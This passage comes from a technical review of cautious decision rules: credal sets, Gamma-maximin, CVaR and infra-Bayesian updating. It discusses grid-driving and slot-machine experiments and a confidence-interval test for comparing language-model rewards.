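Most of the language-model experiments use ensembles and a rule for combining scores, without an explicit set of probabilities. Two recent experiments do use explicit sets, called credal sets, but on much simpler tasks.

In a simulation by Löhr and colleagues, an agent plans a drive across a grid. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on this route end in a crash. A safe detour takes 26 steps. The agent loses 1 point per step and 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and earns 40 for reaching the goal. The short route has an expected reward of 20.4, compared with 14 for the detour.

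The agent doesn't know the crash probabilities and has only a few recorded visits to each hazardous cell. Löhr and colleagues use the relative-likelihood method with α = 0.15 to turn these records into a range of possible crash probabilities for each cell. The top of the range is 85% after one visit without a crash, 21% after eight, and 9% after twenty.

They compare three agents. The first maximises expected reward using the best estimates. The second uses the same estimates but maximises the average reward in the worst 10% of outcomes (conditional value-at-risk). The third maximises that same average under the least favourable probabilities in the credal set, which applies Gamma-maximin to the worst 10% of outcomes instead of to all of them.

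The credal agent never crashed, whether it had one recorded visit per hazardous cell or fifty. The agent that considered the worst 10% of outcomes under its best estimates drove through the hazards when the records contained no crash, because it estimated the probability of a crash as zero. So the credal set prevented crashes when data were scarce.

With plenty of data, the credal agent's safety comes from its focus on bad outcomes. After twenty visits without a crash, even the highest crash probability in the range is below the true 10%, so Gamma-maximin on ordinary expected reward would take the short route. The credal agent avoids it because the worst 10% of drives all end in crashes. Taking the detour lowers expected reward by 6.4 per drive. If that loss seems acceptable, the stated penalty for a crash is probably too low. With a penalty of about 32 instead of 8, an agent that knew the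 true probabilities and maximised expected reward would take the detour too.

The detour also has to be familiar. Even with 1,000 recorded visits to each ordinary cell, the credal set allowed a total crash probability of almost 5% along the detour. A language model's safe responses may not be as well tested. For example, if people have rarely judged refusals on some topic, the cautious choice there could be very unclear.

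Aryal and colleagues test infra-Bayesian agents, whose update preserves the plan that looked best at the start. In their main experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the machine that pays more often also has a small chance of giving −1000 on each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which machine pays more often, but takes the worst case over whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table also assign a probability to the world being risky, and always choose the machine with the higher expected reward.

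| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

When the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger, caution prevented most of the catastrophes. When it had the right probability, the two agents performed equally well in risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, the cautious agent did much worse. The machines differ by 0.4 per pull there, so its regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing the worse machine 99 times, compared with once for the Bayesian agent.

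The Bayesian agent also had to greatly underestimate the probability of a risky world to do so badly. The reported regrets imply that pulling the dangerous machine loses 9.6 on average in a risky world and gains 0.4 in a safe one. For a single pull, an agent that knew which machine was dangerous would avoid it if it thought the probability of a risky world was above 4%. The experiment is good evidence against confidently ruling out danger, but a moderately cautious single probability would have given the same protection.

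Another of their tests supports this reading. One machine's chance of paying is somewhere between 30% and 70%, the other's is between 40% and 80%, and the agent cannot learn more about either. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second machine, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of paying. A Bayesian agent can pick the first if its prior favours that machine, but Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second.

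### Which rules the experiments cover

The language-model experiments above test the mean, the lowest score, the variance penalty, a distance penalty and lower confidence bounds. Hahami and colleagues list related methods, including one by Nicolai Dorka that optimises the lower quantiles of a learned reward distribution. These methods all give each response a single score, which is then used to train the policy. None of the experiments scores a whole policy by its worst case or uses minimax regret.

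None of them uses E-admissibility or maximality to choose responses either. Löhr and colleagues mention both rules as related work, but object that they may accept a known, severe risk because they work with expected values. Their experiments don't involve language models.

The method most similar to maximality is a test that Liu and colleagues use to compare two language models. For each prompt, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference in reward between the two models' answers. They declare a winner only if the whole interval lies on one side of zero, and otherwise record a tie. In one case the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from −1.14 to 1.18, so neither answer won. For a request for a cocktail recipe, the rewards were 1.445 and −0.101 and the interval ran from 0.38 to 2.71, so the first answer won.

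Liu and colleagues treat the errors in the two rewards as independent, although one reward model produced both. If the errors tend to move together, the interval is too wide and the test produces too many ties, much as interval dominance keeps responses that maximality rejects. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference directly would fix this.

The test was used to evaluate finished models, not to train them. If a developer used it to decide when a policy may depart from its default response, the policy might rarely change, because the intervals are more than two points wide and many rewards differ by less than that.
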